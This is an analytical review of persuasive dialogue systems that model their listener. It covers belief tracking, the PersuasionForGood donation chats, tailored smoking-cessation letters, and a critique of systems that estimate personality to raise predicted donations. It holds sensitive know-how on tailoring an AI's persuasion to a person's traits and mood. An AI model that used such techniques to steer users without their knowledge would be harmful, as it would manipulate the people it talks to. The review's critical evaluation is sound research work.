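# Listener modelling in persuasive dialogue systems: tracking and tailoring to the person being persuaded

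## What a persuasive dialogue system can know about its listener

A persuasive dialogue system is a computer program that tries, through conversation, to change what a person thinks or does. Researchers have built such systems to ask for charitable donations, argue about politics and persuade people to leave the path of a wildfire. A review by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), *The future of cognitive strategy-enhanced persuasive dialogue agents*, calls the party who wants the change the "persuader" and the listener the "persuadee". Most recent systems run on large language models, programs that generate text after training on huge amounts of writing. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), lists five factors that affect how persuasive these systems are: whether the system converses or sends a single message, how capable the model is, whether people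 know that an AI wrote the text, how the designers worded the model's instructions, and personalisation, which means using information about the particular listener.

A conversation between two people shows what there is to know about a listener. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired strangers online and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their task pay to the charity Save the Children. In one chat, the persuader first asks whether the listener cares about children's rights. The listener does, and wonders if this is the group through which people used to "sponsor" a child. The persuader sends the charity's website and describes children growing up in the Syrian war. The listener is moved, but also asks, "Are you connected with the NGO yourself?" The persuader is not, and plans to give some of the survey money. The listener checks whose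 pay the donation would come from, offers to match the persuader's gift, and only then mentions running a small NGO in the Philippines with a husband. They agree to give 30 cents each.

### Attributes and state

A listener's attributes are facts that stay fixed for the whole conversation, such as this listener's connection to the NGO in the Philippines. Age, political party and personality are also attributes. Researchers usually measure personality with the Big Five, a standard set of scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The listener's state, which can change during the conversation, includes doubts, beliefs, mood and willingness to agree. For example, this listener doubted the persuader's motives in the middle of the chat, but the doubt was apparently gone a few lines later.

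In this chat, the persuader could have used the attribute early on, since someone who runs a charity hardly needs to hear that small sums matter. But the listener mentioned running one only after offering to give. The listener's state showed earlier, in their questions, which the persuader answered one by one.

A system can know a listener's attributes without knowing their state. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who says, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks". The patient may be worried about side effects, pleased to be keeping track, or quietly thinking of stopping. Each calls for a different answer, but the patient's age and medical history would be the same in all three cases. The field's collections of practice conversations also differ in whether they describe the listener's attributes or state. *A Thousand Faces*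 (2026) contrasts the donation chats, which come with psychological profiles, with CToMPersu, a newer collection that states what each listener believes and wants.

### Where the information comes from

A system can get information about its listener from a survey or a database before the conversation starts. The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gave some models participants' age, gender, education, party and ideology, as well as their opinion on the issue and the reasons for it in their own words. The opinion and reasons are state, so a survey can capture state as well as attributes, but only as it was before the conversation. A database usually holds less information. A political campaign can look up a voter's age and party but will rarely find the voter's reasons for an opinion.

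The system can also infer things about the listener from their replies. *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome* (2024) describes a system that predicts personality during a donation conversation and chooses its responses to fit. Other systems infer beliefs and wishes. This takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants and intends, and to use it to predict or influence them. Inference needs no questionnaire, but it can be wrong, and it can mistake a passing mood for a lasting trait. Zeng (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, computes a new personality estimate at each turn from the latest exchange alone. Personality does not change over ten turns of chat, so if the estimate fluctuates widely, the changes reflect either noise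 or mood.

A system may also have only the conversation text, with no separate step that draws conclusions about the listener. An ordinary chatbot instructed to raise money is one example. It can still respond to the person. If the listener asks about the persuader's ties to the charity, a competent language model will answer the question without first labelling the listener "suspicious".

### The hidden state and the running estimate

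Engineers worked out the mathematics for this before large language models, for telephone systems that had to cope with bad speech recognition. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews that work. A POMDP, or "partially observable Markov decision process", describes repeated choices when the thing that matters most can't be observed directly.

At turn $t$ the listener is in some state $s_t$, which the system cannot see. What the system has is an estimate $b_t$, which gives a probability to every state the listener might be in. The system produces an utterance $a_t$. The utterance may shift the listener's state, and the listener then makes a reply, $o_{t+1}$. The system updates its estimate with Bayes' rule:

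$$b_{t+1}(s') = \eta \, P(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum on the right carries the old estimate forward, allowing for the chance that the utterance itself changed the listener's mind. The term before it is the probability that a listener in state $s'$ would give this reply. The factor $\eta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose half of all listeners distrust a charity. After a certain opening line, 70% of the distrustful listeners and 30% of the others ask who runs the charity. If a listener asks, and the opening line changed nobody's mind, the probability that they distrust the charity rises from 50% to 70% (0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15)).

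The last piece is the policy $\pi$, a rule that takes the estimate $b_t$ and the conversation so far, $h_t$, and picks the next utterance, $a_t = \pi(b_t, h_t)$. Designers train the policy to maximize reward, which in persuasion can be as simple as 1 if the listener agrees in the end and 0 otherwise.

Persuasion fits this framework less well in one respect. Some of the telephone systems that Young and colleagues reviewed assumed that the caller's goal stays constant, which is reasonable when somebody wants a cheap hotel. But a persuader tries to change the listener's state, so a persuasive system depends heavily on $P(s' \mid s, a_t)$, the probability that a given utterance moves a listener from one state to another. This probability is also hard to learn, because transcripts record what people typed but not what they were thinking.

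The estimate can guide questions as well as arguments. Wang and colleagues separate persuasive appeals, which argue for the request, from persuasive inquiries, such as asking whether the listener has given to charity before. An inquiry may not persuade the listener by itself, but the persuader can make use of the answer. For each possible action, the healthcare system that Luo and colleagues built adds the expected uncertainty about the user after the next reply to the expected distance between that reply and the preferred one. It takes the action with the lowest total, so it can choose a question over an argument when its estimate of the user is uncertain enough.

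### Explicit models and implicit adaptation

An explicit listener model is a separate, human-readable estimate, like $b_t$, that the system passes to the component that chooses the next utterance. It does not have to be a full set of probabilities. At each turn, the system in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) infers an intention, a desire and a belief, and uses them with the history to choose a strategy. In Zeng's design, the policy receives the dialogue text with predicted personality scores attached. The scores are multiplied by a switch that is either 1 or 0, so at 0 the policy gets only the text.

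With implicit adaptation, the system makes no separate estimate of the listener, and the rule becomes $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. The wildfire system in *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) works roughly this way. *DiPS* describes the resident as having hidden beliefs, emotions and perceptions of risk, but the system never estimates them. It converts the resident's recent replies into a string of numbers, from which nobody could tell whether the resident is frightened. It then uses the numbers to score several speaking styles (empathetic or directive, for instance) by how likely each is to end in evacuation, and has a language model write the next message in the highest-scoring style.

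An explicit estimate of the listener may not work better than an implicit one. An estimate that a system infers from the conversation adds no facts about the listener, so a policy that made perfect use of the text would gain nothing from it. Real policies are imperfect, so writing down "this person doubts where the money goes" might help a model act on that doubt, or help designers find out why a conversation failed. It might also lock in a wrong guess. Survey answers can give the persuader facts that the listener never brings up in the conversation.

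### The added effect of knowing the listener

The key measure for all of these designs is the added effect, which is the outcome when the persuader has the listener's true profile minus the outcome with a generic control. The outcome might be the share of people who donate or the average change in opinion. In the control, the same persuader argues for the same thing at the same length, but without the profile. These conditions must match because a better model, an easier topic or a longer message could each persuade people regardless of the profile.

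Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, came close to this design. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on the same set of political issues, some using the reader's real details, some using wrong details and some using none. The conditions did not match exactly, because the instructions for the tailored messages described the model as a specialist in microtargeting and those for the generic messages did not.

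In a live conversation, the generic control still receives every reply and can adapt to the listener without a profile. The added effect therefore measures what the profile contributes beyond this implicit adaptation. A result of zero could mean that the profile was useless or that the persuader had inferred the same information from the chat.

An invented example shows how large the added effect can be. It has two equally common types of listener and two appeals. The table gives the share of listeners each appeal persuades.

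| | Type A | Type B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Appeal 2 | 45% | 55% | 50% |

A persuader who uses the same appeal on everyone wins over 50% of listeners, whichever appeal it is. A persuader who knows each listener's type uses appeal 1 on type A and appeal 2 on type B, and wins over 60% and 55% of them respectively, or 57.5% on average. Perfect knowledge of type therefore adds 7.5 percentage points, the most any listener model can add with these two appeals.

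If the persuader relies on a classifier that is right 70% of the time for both types, type A listeners get the better appeal in 70% of cases and the worse one in the rest. The persuader then persuades 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 45, or 55.5%, of them. For type B, the sum is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 40, or 50.5%. The average is 53%, a gain of 3 of the possible 7.5 percentage points.

A single reply as informative as the question about who runs the charity would give that 70% accuracy. Taking the majority of three independent replies of the same quality would raise accuracy to 78.4% and the share of listeners won over to about 54.3%. That is a modest gain for two more questions, and some listeners would presumably have left by then.

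If the classifier is always wrong, the persuader wins only 42.5% of the time. Some experiments compare messages tailored to the listener's true profile with a control tailored to somebody else's. In the example, that comparison gives a difference of 15 points, twice the added effect, because half of the difference is harm done by the wrong profile.

All of this depends on the numbers in the table. If appeal 2 won 30% of type B instead of 55%, appeal 1 would be the better choice for both types, by 15 points for type A and 10 for type B. The types would still differ a great deal, since appeal 1 would win 60% of type A and 40% of type B. But a persuader who knew every listener's type would use appeal 1 on everyone and win 50%, the same as one who knew nothing about the listeners and used the stronger appeal, so knowing the types would add nothing. A persuader who kept using appeal 2 on type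 B would win only 45%.

Hackenburg and Margetts note that microtargeting relies on different groups responding differently to different messages. The changed table meets that condition, but there is still nothing to gain from tailoring. For tailoring to help, the best message for one group must not be the best for the other. Medical statisticians, who face the same problem with drugs, call this a qualitative interaction, which *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* defines as one treatment being superior for one group of patients and the alternative for the rest. In the weaker kind, a quantitative interaction, the groups benefit by different amounts but the same treatment is best for both. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of tamoxifen, which helps patients with either of two kinds of early breast cancer but helps those with one kind more. A doctor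 choosing between tamoxifen and nothing would learn little of use from knowing which kind a patient had. Interactions can also fall between these extremes. In the simulated trials of *Leveraging win time endpoint and combining moderators for personalized treatment recommendation*, the gain from choosing treatments person by person generally grew as the interaction became more qualitative.

The generic control also has to be a good message. In the changed example, a persuader who picked an appeal at random would win 43.75%. A persuader with perfect knowledge of the listener would win 6.25 points more, but entirely because appeal 1 is the better appeal. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News, 2023) describes an experiment in which some participants saw a political advertisement picked to suit them, some saw one picked at random, and some saw the single advertisement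 that had done best with everyone in an earlier round. Only the comparison with the last group measures the value of knowing who is watching.

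## The case for tailoring to traits, and the PersuasionForGood dialogues

Tailoring helps only when different people need different messages. Researchers who favour tailoring to traits think this is common, and that a persuader can use a listener's lasting characteristics to choose the message. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Lukin, Anand and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which stressing losses worked better on neurotic people and stressing gains on extraverts. If that holds generally, a persuader with a listener's personality scores could pick the better message before the listener types anything.

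### The psychology behind tailoring

Supporters of tailoring often cite the elaboration likelihood model, set out in Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). In this model, "elaboration" means how much the listener thinks about a message, and it determines whether the message persuades through its substance or through the speaker's appearance and manner. Petty (2020) describes a continuum from low to high thinking. People think more when the issue affects them personally and less when something distracts them.

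In an experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the quality of a message's arguments, the expertise of its source, and whether the issue was personally relevant to participants. Participants' attitudes depended mainly on the quality of the arguments when the issue mattered to them, and mainly on the source's expertise when it didn't.

Wang and colleagues use this theory to justify personalised persuasion. They consider it superficial to add a person's name and title to a message. They argue that the persuader has to understand how the person sees the world and write something that makes them want to think about the request and agree to it.

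If relevance makes people judge arguments more closely, as the theory holds, a tailored message with weak arguments could do worse than a generic one that the listener barely reads. The theory also leaves open what the persuader should tailor to. Petty and colleagues created relevance in the experiment, so it was not a trait of the participants. A message could become relevant by addressing a listener's current worry just as well as by suiting their personality.

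### Letters to smokers

Health researchers tested tailoring well before anyone built a persuasive chatbot. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pools 57 studies of tailored printed health material, with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between receiving tailored material and changing behaviour was 0.074. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, this correlation would mean that about 54% of the tailored group changed, compared with 46% of the comparison group. The effect is small, but useful for something as cheap as a leaflet.

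Some trials of tailoring lack a well-matched generic control. Cancer Research UK's *Personalised invite can encourage more people to quit smoking* (2017) describes a trial in which 17% of smokers who got a letter about their own risk of illness started a stop-smoking course, twice the rate among those who got a standard advert. But a personal letter and an advert differ in more than the facts about the reader, so the doubling may not all be due to those facts.

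An earlier trial in Aberdeen had a much better control. In *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001) tested STOP, a program that wrote letters to smokers from their answers to a four-page questionnaire. The program sorted smokers into seven categories, according to whether they meant to quit and whether their dislikes about smoking outweighed their likes. It then used their other answers to fill in details, such as a paragraph on stress for a smoker who worried about it. For the control letter, the researchers ran the program on a blank questionnaire and tidied up the result, so both letters came from the same stock of text.

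The researchers randomly divided 2,553 participants into three groups. After six months, they asked everyone who claimed to have quit for a saliva sample. The samples confirmed that 3.5% of the tailored-letter group had stopped smoking (30 of 857), compared with 4.4% of the standard-letter group (37 of 846) and 2.6% of those who got no advice letter (22 of 850). The tailored letter did no better than the standard one. A rough calculation from these counts puts the effect of tailoring, compared with the standard letter, between a loss of 2.7 percentage points and a gain of 1, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

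At follow-up, 64% of people who received a tailored letter remembered it, compared with 46% for the standard letter, and more of them had kept it. (About a fifth of the people who had received no such letter also said they remembered getting one.) Yet the tailored and standard groups did not differ significantly in how useful or relevant they found their letters. This fits poorly with the theory, in which tailoring is meant to make letters more relevant.

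Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, considered four explanations but could not tell which was right. A letter from your doctor may have the same effect whatever it says. Tailoring may need far more information than a multiple-choice questionnaire provides. STOP may simply have been a poor system, or it may have helped some groups, such as heavy smokers, but the trial was too small to detect it.

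Some evidence suggests that STOP tailored badly. The most common complaint about the content was that it gave too little practical advice on how to stop. The program followed a theory that only smokers at a certain stage are ready for such advice, and included it in about a third of its letters. The standard letter gave the advice to everyone who received it. If the advice was useful to most smokers, tailoring removed the most helpful part from most of the tailored letters.

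It is also plausible that these systems need richer information. In a small pilot study, a single mother told the researchers that she had started smoking again because of the stress of a child's tantrum. The questionnaire had no box for that, but she might well have mentioned it in a conversation.

STOP tailored mainly to smokers' intentions, attitudes and obstacles to quitting, and didn't use personality scores. Its failure suggests that a questionnaire may be of limited help to a persuader, but someone who favours tailoring to personality could reasonably argue that the trial tested the wrong facts about people.

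### Personality and emotional arguments

Lukin and colleagues did test personality, giving a ten-question Big Five test to 637 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers from this pool then marked their opinion on an issue, such as whether to allow the death penalty, on a slider from -5 to 5 before and after reading one text. Some read a balanced summary of both sides written by experts. Others read a short exchange from an online debate forum, which was either factual (a reply about the cost of execution drugs in Texas) or emotional (a reply about what burglars who threaten your family deserve).

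The balanced summaries changed opinions most. Among people who did not start with extreme views, the average change was 0.62 points after a summary, 0.39 after a factual exchange and 0.37 after an emotional one. Overall, the effects of factual and emotional exchanges did not differ significantly.

To look for effects of personality, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier to predict each person's response: a large move towards "yes", a large move towards "no", or neither. They trained it with and without the personality scores and compared the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a classifier finds more of the true cases and picks out fewer false ones. Adding all five traits raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones and from 0.51 to 0.52 for the summaries. For emotional exchanges, adding openness, conscientiousness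 or agreeableness alone also raised F1. The paper's main claim, that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments, is based on this result.

The claim goes further than the evidence. Better predictions show that personality was related to how people responded, but a trait that made people resist persuasion would improve predictions just as much as one that made them easy to persuade. Lukin and colleagues don't report how far each personality type moved after each kind of text. The gain for emotional exchanges also looks smaller when measured by accuracy, which rose from 53% to 56%. With 980 responses to those exchanges, that is at most about 30 more correct predictions.

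There is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to tailor. Lukin and colleagues write that the balanced texts were more successful with all personality types. So even if open people do respond more strongly to emotional arguments than other people do, a persuader who wanted to change as many minds as possible would send everyone the summary. That would be a quantitative interaction, like the one with tamoxifen. (A balanced summary doesn't push readers in any particular direction, of course, so a campaigner may have no use for it.)

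Later researchers have tended to repeat the stronger version. *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (2018) cites Lukin and colleagues as showing that emotional arguments persuade some audiences better than factual ones. Wang and colleagues also cite the personality finding, but point out that data on single exchanges are hard to use for designing a system that has to hold a whole conversation.

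### How Wang and colleagues collected the dialogues

Wang and colleagues collected the PersuasionForGood dialogues to fill that gap. The dataset has 1,017 conversations about charity between 1,285 people from Mechanical Turk. Other researchers built a donation chatbot on it in 2020 and have used it to train programs that estimate personality, so any weakness in it matters beyond the original paper.

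Before the conversation, each participant filled in a survey that produced 23 psychological scores. Five scores, based on 25 questions, were for the Big Five personality traits. Six, based on 23 questions, were for "moral foundations", or how much weight a person gives to things like care, fairness and authority. Ten were for personal values such as benevolence and tradition, and two were for rational and intuitive decision-making styles. The survey had only ten questions for the ten values and four for the two styles, so some of these scores are probably noisy.

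The researchers then randomly assigned the roles of persuader and listener. Persuaders got tips on strategy with example sentences, while listeners knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Each person had to take at least ten turns. Afterwards, both privately entered how much of their pay they wanted to give, up to all of it. Of the listeners, 545 (54%) gave something, as did 424 (42%) of the persuaders. Nobody was asked for money without a conversation, so we can't tell how many of the 545 listeners would have given anyway.

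Because the donations were real money, the researchers could check whether listeners kept their promises. In the part of the collection they studied most closely, 236 listeners agreed during the chat to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. A system that counted a "yes" in the chat as success would have been wrong about many of them.

Four research assistants labelled every sentence the persuaders wrote in 300 of the dialogues. Their scheme has seven persuasive appeals and three persuasive inquiries.

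| Strategy | What the persuader does | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence that a donation helps | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tries to stir empathy, anger or guilt, or tells a moving story | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or reputation | 779 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request, to be followed by a larger one | 134 |
| Self-modeling | Says that they will donate themselves | 150 |
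| Personal story | Describes somebody's experience of giving or being helped | 91 |
| Donation information | Explains how the donation works | 362 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks if the listener knows the charity | 167 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks what the listener thinks or wants to know about it | 180 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the listener's own experience, such as past giving | 151 |

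Another 1,737 sentences were greetings, thanks, direct requests and other things that the researchers did not count as strategies.

Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network to apply these labels automatically, since a system that learns from human persuaders has to recognise their strategies. The best version labelled 74.8% of sentences correctly. Its macro F1, which averages F1 across all categories and so gives rare strategies as much weight as common ones, was 59.6%.

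A program that always guessed the most common label, "no strategy", would be right about 40% of the time. The researchers give this baseline as 18.1%, but that is the share of credibility appeals. The network is still clearly more accurate than the 40% baseline, though by less than the published comparison suggests.

Many of the network's errors came from sentences that do two things at once. For example, "Even five cents can help save children's life" asks for a small sum and gives a reason for donating. The network sometimes misclassified such requests as logical appeals and personal stories as emotional appeals.

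### Who gave, and which strategies worked on whom

Across the whole collection, listeners were more likely to donate if they were older, more agreeable, more concerned with caring for others, more benevolent in their values or more rational in their decision-making. Agreeableness and care had the clearest effects. Each extra point of agreeableness multiplied the odds of donating by about 1.8, which would raise a 54% chance of giving to about 68%. Wang and colleagues also report that intuitive decision-makers were less likely to donate, but their coefficient, -0.02, is practically zero.

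These are main effects, which could help a charity decide whom to ask but not what to say. Wang and colleagues recognise this, writing that if strategies worked equally well on everyone, a persuasive agent "wouldn't need to pay any attention to the targeted audience's attribute".

On average across listeners, only one of the ten strategies, donation information, was associated with more donations. The causation may run the other way, as the researchers acknowledge, because people who have already decided to give are the ones who ask how to donate.

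Wang and colleagues highlight two interactions between strategies and traits. Emotional appeals were associated with more donations among extraverted listeners, and personal questions with more donations among neurotic ones. Neither strategy had a noticeable effect on average, so if it helps with one kind of listener, it presumably hurts with the opposite kind. If these patterns are real, they support the trait view, because a persuader should then use emotional appeals with extraverts and avoid them with introverts.

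It is far from clear that these effects are real. The analysis covered only 252 listeners, because it was limited to the 300 labelled dialogues and some people took part more than once. The appendix tables test each of the ten strategies against five personality traits, six moral foundations and two decision styles, which makes 130 tests. The researchers counted a result as significant if p was below 0.05, meaning that a result at least that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. If none of the effects were real, about 6.5 of the 130 tests would still be expected to pass by chance.

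At least 11 tests passed the 0.05 threshold. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce 11 or more passes about 6% of the time, so some of the results may be real. But the tests weren't independent, because they all used the same listeners and traits such as agreeableness and care overlap, so false positives could easily come in clusters. There is also no way to tell which of the 11 are false positives. Lukin and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Here that would lower the threshold to about 0.0004, but Wang and colleagues don't mention any correction.

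Wang and colleagues write that they especially expected differences by agreeableness, care, benevolence and rational decision-making. The interactions they highlight all involve other traits, namely extraversion, neuroticism and respect for authority. The interaction between respect for authority and being asked personal questions was negative.

Persuaders also chose their own strategies. Because roles were assigned at random, they couldn't pick their listeners, but they could respond to whatever the listener said. An extravert might talk warmly about their own children, which could prompt the persuader to describe children in Syria. If that listener then donates, the donation counts as evidence for the emotional appeal, although the listener may have been about to give anyway. To separate the appeal's effect from the listener's existing willingness to give, the researchers would have had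 to assign strategies to persuaders at random.

Even then, 252 listeners would have been too few. In the invented example in the previous section, appeal 1 did better by 15 percentage points with type A, and appeal 2 by 10 points with type B. With 252 people split evenly among the four combinations of appeal and type, a study would detect an interaction that large at p < 0.05 only about half the time, and about 6% of the time with the threshold corrected for 130 tests. So the dialogues aren't much evidence against the trait view either, because an analysis of them could easily have missed a difference worth acting on.

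Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into the interactions until someone has labelled the remaining 717 conversations. Still, they conclude that the evidence supports differences between listeners, and on that basis their next step is a system that tailors its messages to the individual.

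## Systems that estimate personality and mood during a conversation

Wang and colleagues learned their listeners' personalities from a survey that every listener filled in. A charity's chatbot will rarely have that information, since few people would answer 25 questions about themselves before being asked for money. Engineers who wanted to tailor messages to personality therefore tried to estimate it from what listeners typed.

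An earlier system could adapt to people without estimating any lasting trait. *How to Ask for Donations?* (Tran, Alikhani and Litman, 2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices work best, to order a chatbot's appeals. According to *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025), the order depended on the conversation so far and on how inclined the listener seemed to donate.

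Between 2024 and 2026, researchers at KDDI Research, the laboratory of a Japanese telecommunications company, built a series of systems that estimate the listener's traits, most of them with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. The systems all use the PersuasionForGood dialogues and are a direct attempt to build the personalised persuader that Wang and colleagues had planned.

### How the KDDI systems work

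The first system, described in *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome*, uses the language model BERT to convert every message into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Messages with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. All the later steps use these numbers instead of the words.

A neural network then estimates the listener's five personality scores from one exchange, meaning a message from each side. The researchers trained it on the listeners' survey results, so every exchange in a conversation has the same five scores as its correct answer, whether the listener is saying hello or refusing to donate.

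The transcripts contain only one version of each conversation, so they don't show how a listener would have replied to a different message. To fill this gap, the researchers assume that each reply depends on four things:

$$u_{t+1} = f(u_t, a_t, p_t, \varepsilon_{t+1})$$

Here $u_t$ is the listener's last message, $a_t$ is the persuader's next one, $p_t$ is the personality estimate, and the noise term $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ covers everything else that affected the reply.

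A program called BiCoGAN learns the function $f$. One part generates replies, and another estimates the inputs, including the noise, that could have produced a given reply. A third part is trained to distinguish real combinations of inputs and replies from generated ones, while the first two are trained to produce combinations that it misclassifies. After training, the researchers can replace the persuader's real message with another from the transcripts and generate a reply that this listener might have given. They call the results counterfactual dialogues. For the 2024 system, they made 100 alternative versions of the dialogues, choosing the replacement messages at random.

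Another network, trained on the real dialogues and donations, predicts how much the listener gives at the end. This prediction is the reward. Finally, the system uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each possible message will eventually bring:

$$Q(u, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(u', a') \,\right]$$

The value of message $a$ after the listener says $u$ is the expected immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the best message $a'$ after the listener's next reply, $u'$. The factor $\gamma$, set to 0.9, makes later rewards count slightly less. The reward is zero until the last turn, so the predicted donation gradually raises the value of the earlier messages that led to it. At each turn, the system chooses the candidate message with the highest value.

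Human persuaders in the 2024 experiment raised $477.62 in real donations. The reward model predicted $506.82 for the new system's dialogues and $453.02 for those of a version without personality estimates. By this measure, a system trained to raise donations did better than the human persuaders only when it had the estimates.

Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion*, chose the replacement messages more carefully. They trained two language models to label messages with 50 strategies, 27 for persuaders and 23 for listeners. They ran a causal discovery program, which searches data for patterns that suggest cause and effect, and it found 36 links from a listener strategy to a persuader strategy. Half of the links lead to logical appeals, including one from listeners asking about the charity. The system follows a link to choose a strategy, then retrieves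 a real message that uses it.

These links run from the listener to the persuader, so they describe how human persuaders tended to respond, not which responses led to donations. Following them probably makes the generated conversations more coherent, because the persuader gives a typical reply instead of a random one.

### Predicted donations with and without personality

Zeng and colleagues also tried a second generator, based on kernel quantile regression. It finds where the real reply fell within the range of likely replies and puts the counterfactual reply at the same point in its own range, without estimating the noise. The researchers ran both generators with and without personality estimates and added up the predicted donations.

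| Generator | Dialogues | Replacement messages | Without personality | With personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiCoGAN | 300 labelled | Random | $487.09 | $700.97 |
| BiCoGAN | 300 labelled | Chosen by strategy | $573.68 | $753.20 |
| BiCoGAN | All 1,017 | Chosen by strategy | $1,958.12 | $3,008.50 |
| Kernel quantile regression | 300 labelled | Random | $562.27 | $562.35 |
| Kernel quantile regression | 300 labelled | Chosen by strategy | $697.55 | $697.58 |
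| Kernel quantile regression | All 1,017 | Chosen by strategy | $2,757.70 | $2,905.03 |

Every figure in the table is a prediction by the reward model. The researchers ran no field experiment and built no interface for people to use, so nobody talked to any version of the system or was persuaded by it.

When messages were chosen by strategy, personality estimates raised predicted donations on the labelled dialogues by 31% with BiCoGAN and by three cents with kernel quantile regression. On the full collection, the gains were 54% with BiCoGAN and 5% with kernel quantile regression. Both generators model the same people's replies, so a large effect of personality on those replies should appear with both. Zeng and colleagues put more weight on BiCoGAN because its generated replies were closer to the real ones on a plot. That is a reason to prefer BiCoGAN, but it doesn't explain why personality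 matters so much in one simulation and hardly at all in the other.

The rows with random messages suggest that BiCoGAN's gain has little to do with tailoring. Adding personality estimates raised the predicted total by $213.88 when messages were picked at random, without adapting to the listener, and by $179.52 when they were chosen by strategy. In both cases, the estimates go only into the generator, where they change the listener's simulated replies, and the method for choosing replacement messages doesn't use them. The experiment therefore measures how predicted donations change when the simulated listener changes, not the added effect of a persuader knowing the listener.

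The predicted donations are also implausibly high. They total $3,008.50 over 1,017 dialogues, an average of $2.96 each, but participants earned only $2 for the task. Even without personality estimates, the predicted average is $1.93. In the actual dialogues, 46% of listeners gave nothing. A few recorded donations did exceed $2, and the researchers capped those at $10, but there were too few to explain such a high average.

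Zeng and colleagues trust the reward model because its predicted donations for the real dialogues add up to nearly the real total. A model that predicted the average donation for everyone would also pass that test, so a better one is whether the model can tell generous listeners from the rest. In a later paper, Zeng tested a new donation predictor on dialogues outside its training data, and it explained only about 16% of the variation in donations.

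Generated dialogues are harder still for the reward model, which learned from real ones. An example in the companion paper by Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, whose system doesn't estimate personality, shows how much this might matter. A real listener gave 5 cents after the persuader asked for a small first donation. If the persuader makes a logical appeal instead, the predicted donation is 10 cents with text from real dialogues and $1 with text generated by BiCoGAN. Both cases use the same strategy, so the tenfold difference comes from the generated text.

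### Reading personality from one exchange

The personality estimates would be interesting if they were accurate, whatever one thinks of the predicted donations. Zeng and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 from a single exchange, which means that the network accounts for 83% of the variation in the survey scores. This is an extraordinary claim, given that one of the dialogues opens with "Good Evening" and "Hello there. how are you?", which almost anybody could have written.

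It may even be better than a perfect judge of character could do. Each trait score comes from five survey questions, and people don't answer such questions exactly the same way twice. If the scores from two sittings correlated at 0.8, a judge who knew everyone's true personality would reach an R² of only about 0.8, because the rest of the variation would be measurement error.

It is also odd that shorter inputs gave more accurate estimates in the 2024 paper, since more conversation should reveal more about a person. The network reached an R² of 0.387 with four exchanges and 0.319 with eight, and the researchers settled on a single exchange.

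A likely explanation is that the test included people whose other messages were in the training data. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which means they split the data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They don't say whether they split it by listener or by exchange. A conversation has about 12 exchanges, all labelled with the same five scores. If they split by exchange, around four-fifths of a listener's other exchanges would be in the training data. The network could then identify the conversation, perhaps from the topic or a habit of skipping capital letters, and reproduce the scores from training without learning anything about personality.

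Such a leak could also explain the poor results with longer inputs, if these gave the network fewer examples of each listener to memorise. But fewer examples would also make it harder to learn patterns that apply to new listeners, so the poor results don't prove there was a leak. Splitting the data by listener and testing again would settle the question.

The researchers' method of calculating R² may also have raised it. If they pooled all five traits, a network that gave every listener the same average profile would account for some of the variation, because people generally rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. Pooling traits with different averages would also increase the variance of the scores, and the published errors are consistent with this. An R² of 0.83 with a mean squared error of 0.166 implies a variance of about 0.98, whereas the 2024 figures imply about 0.72 for almost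 exactly the same people.

Another accuracy figure from the 2025 paper is hard to reconcile with later work. Zeng and colleagues report 92.3% accuracy in labelling strategies, but in 2026 Zeng used a newer language model for the same 50 labels, also with five-fold cross-validation, and got 68.3%. Zeng is also more cautious about personality in the 2026 paper, reporting a detectable match between the predicted and real profiles but conceding that "substantial variance remains unexplained".

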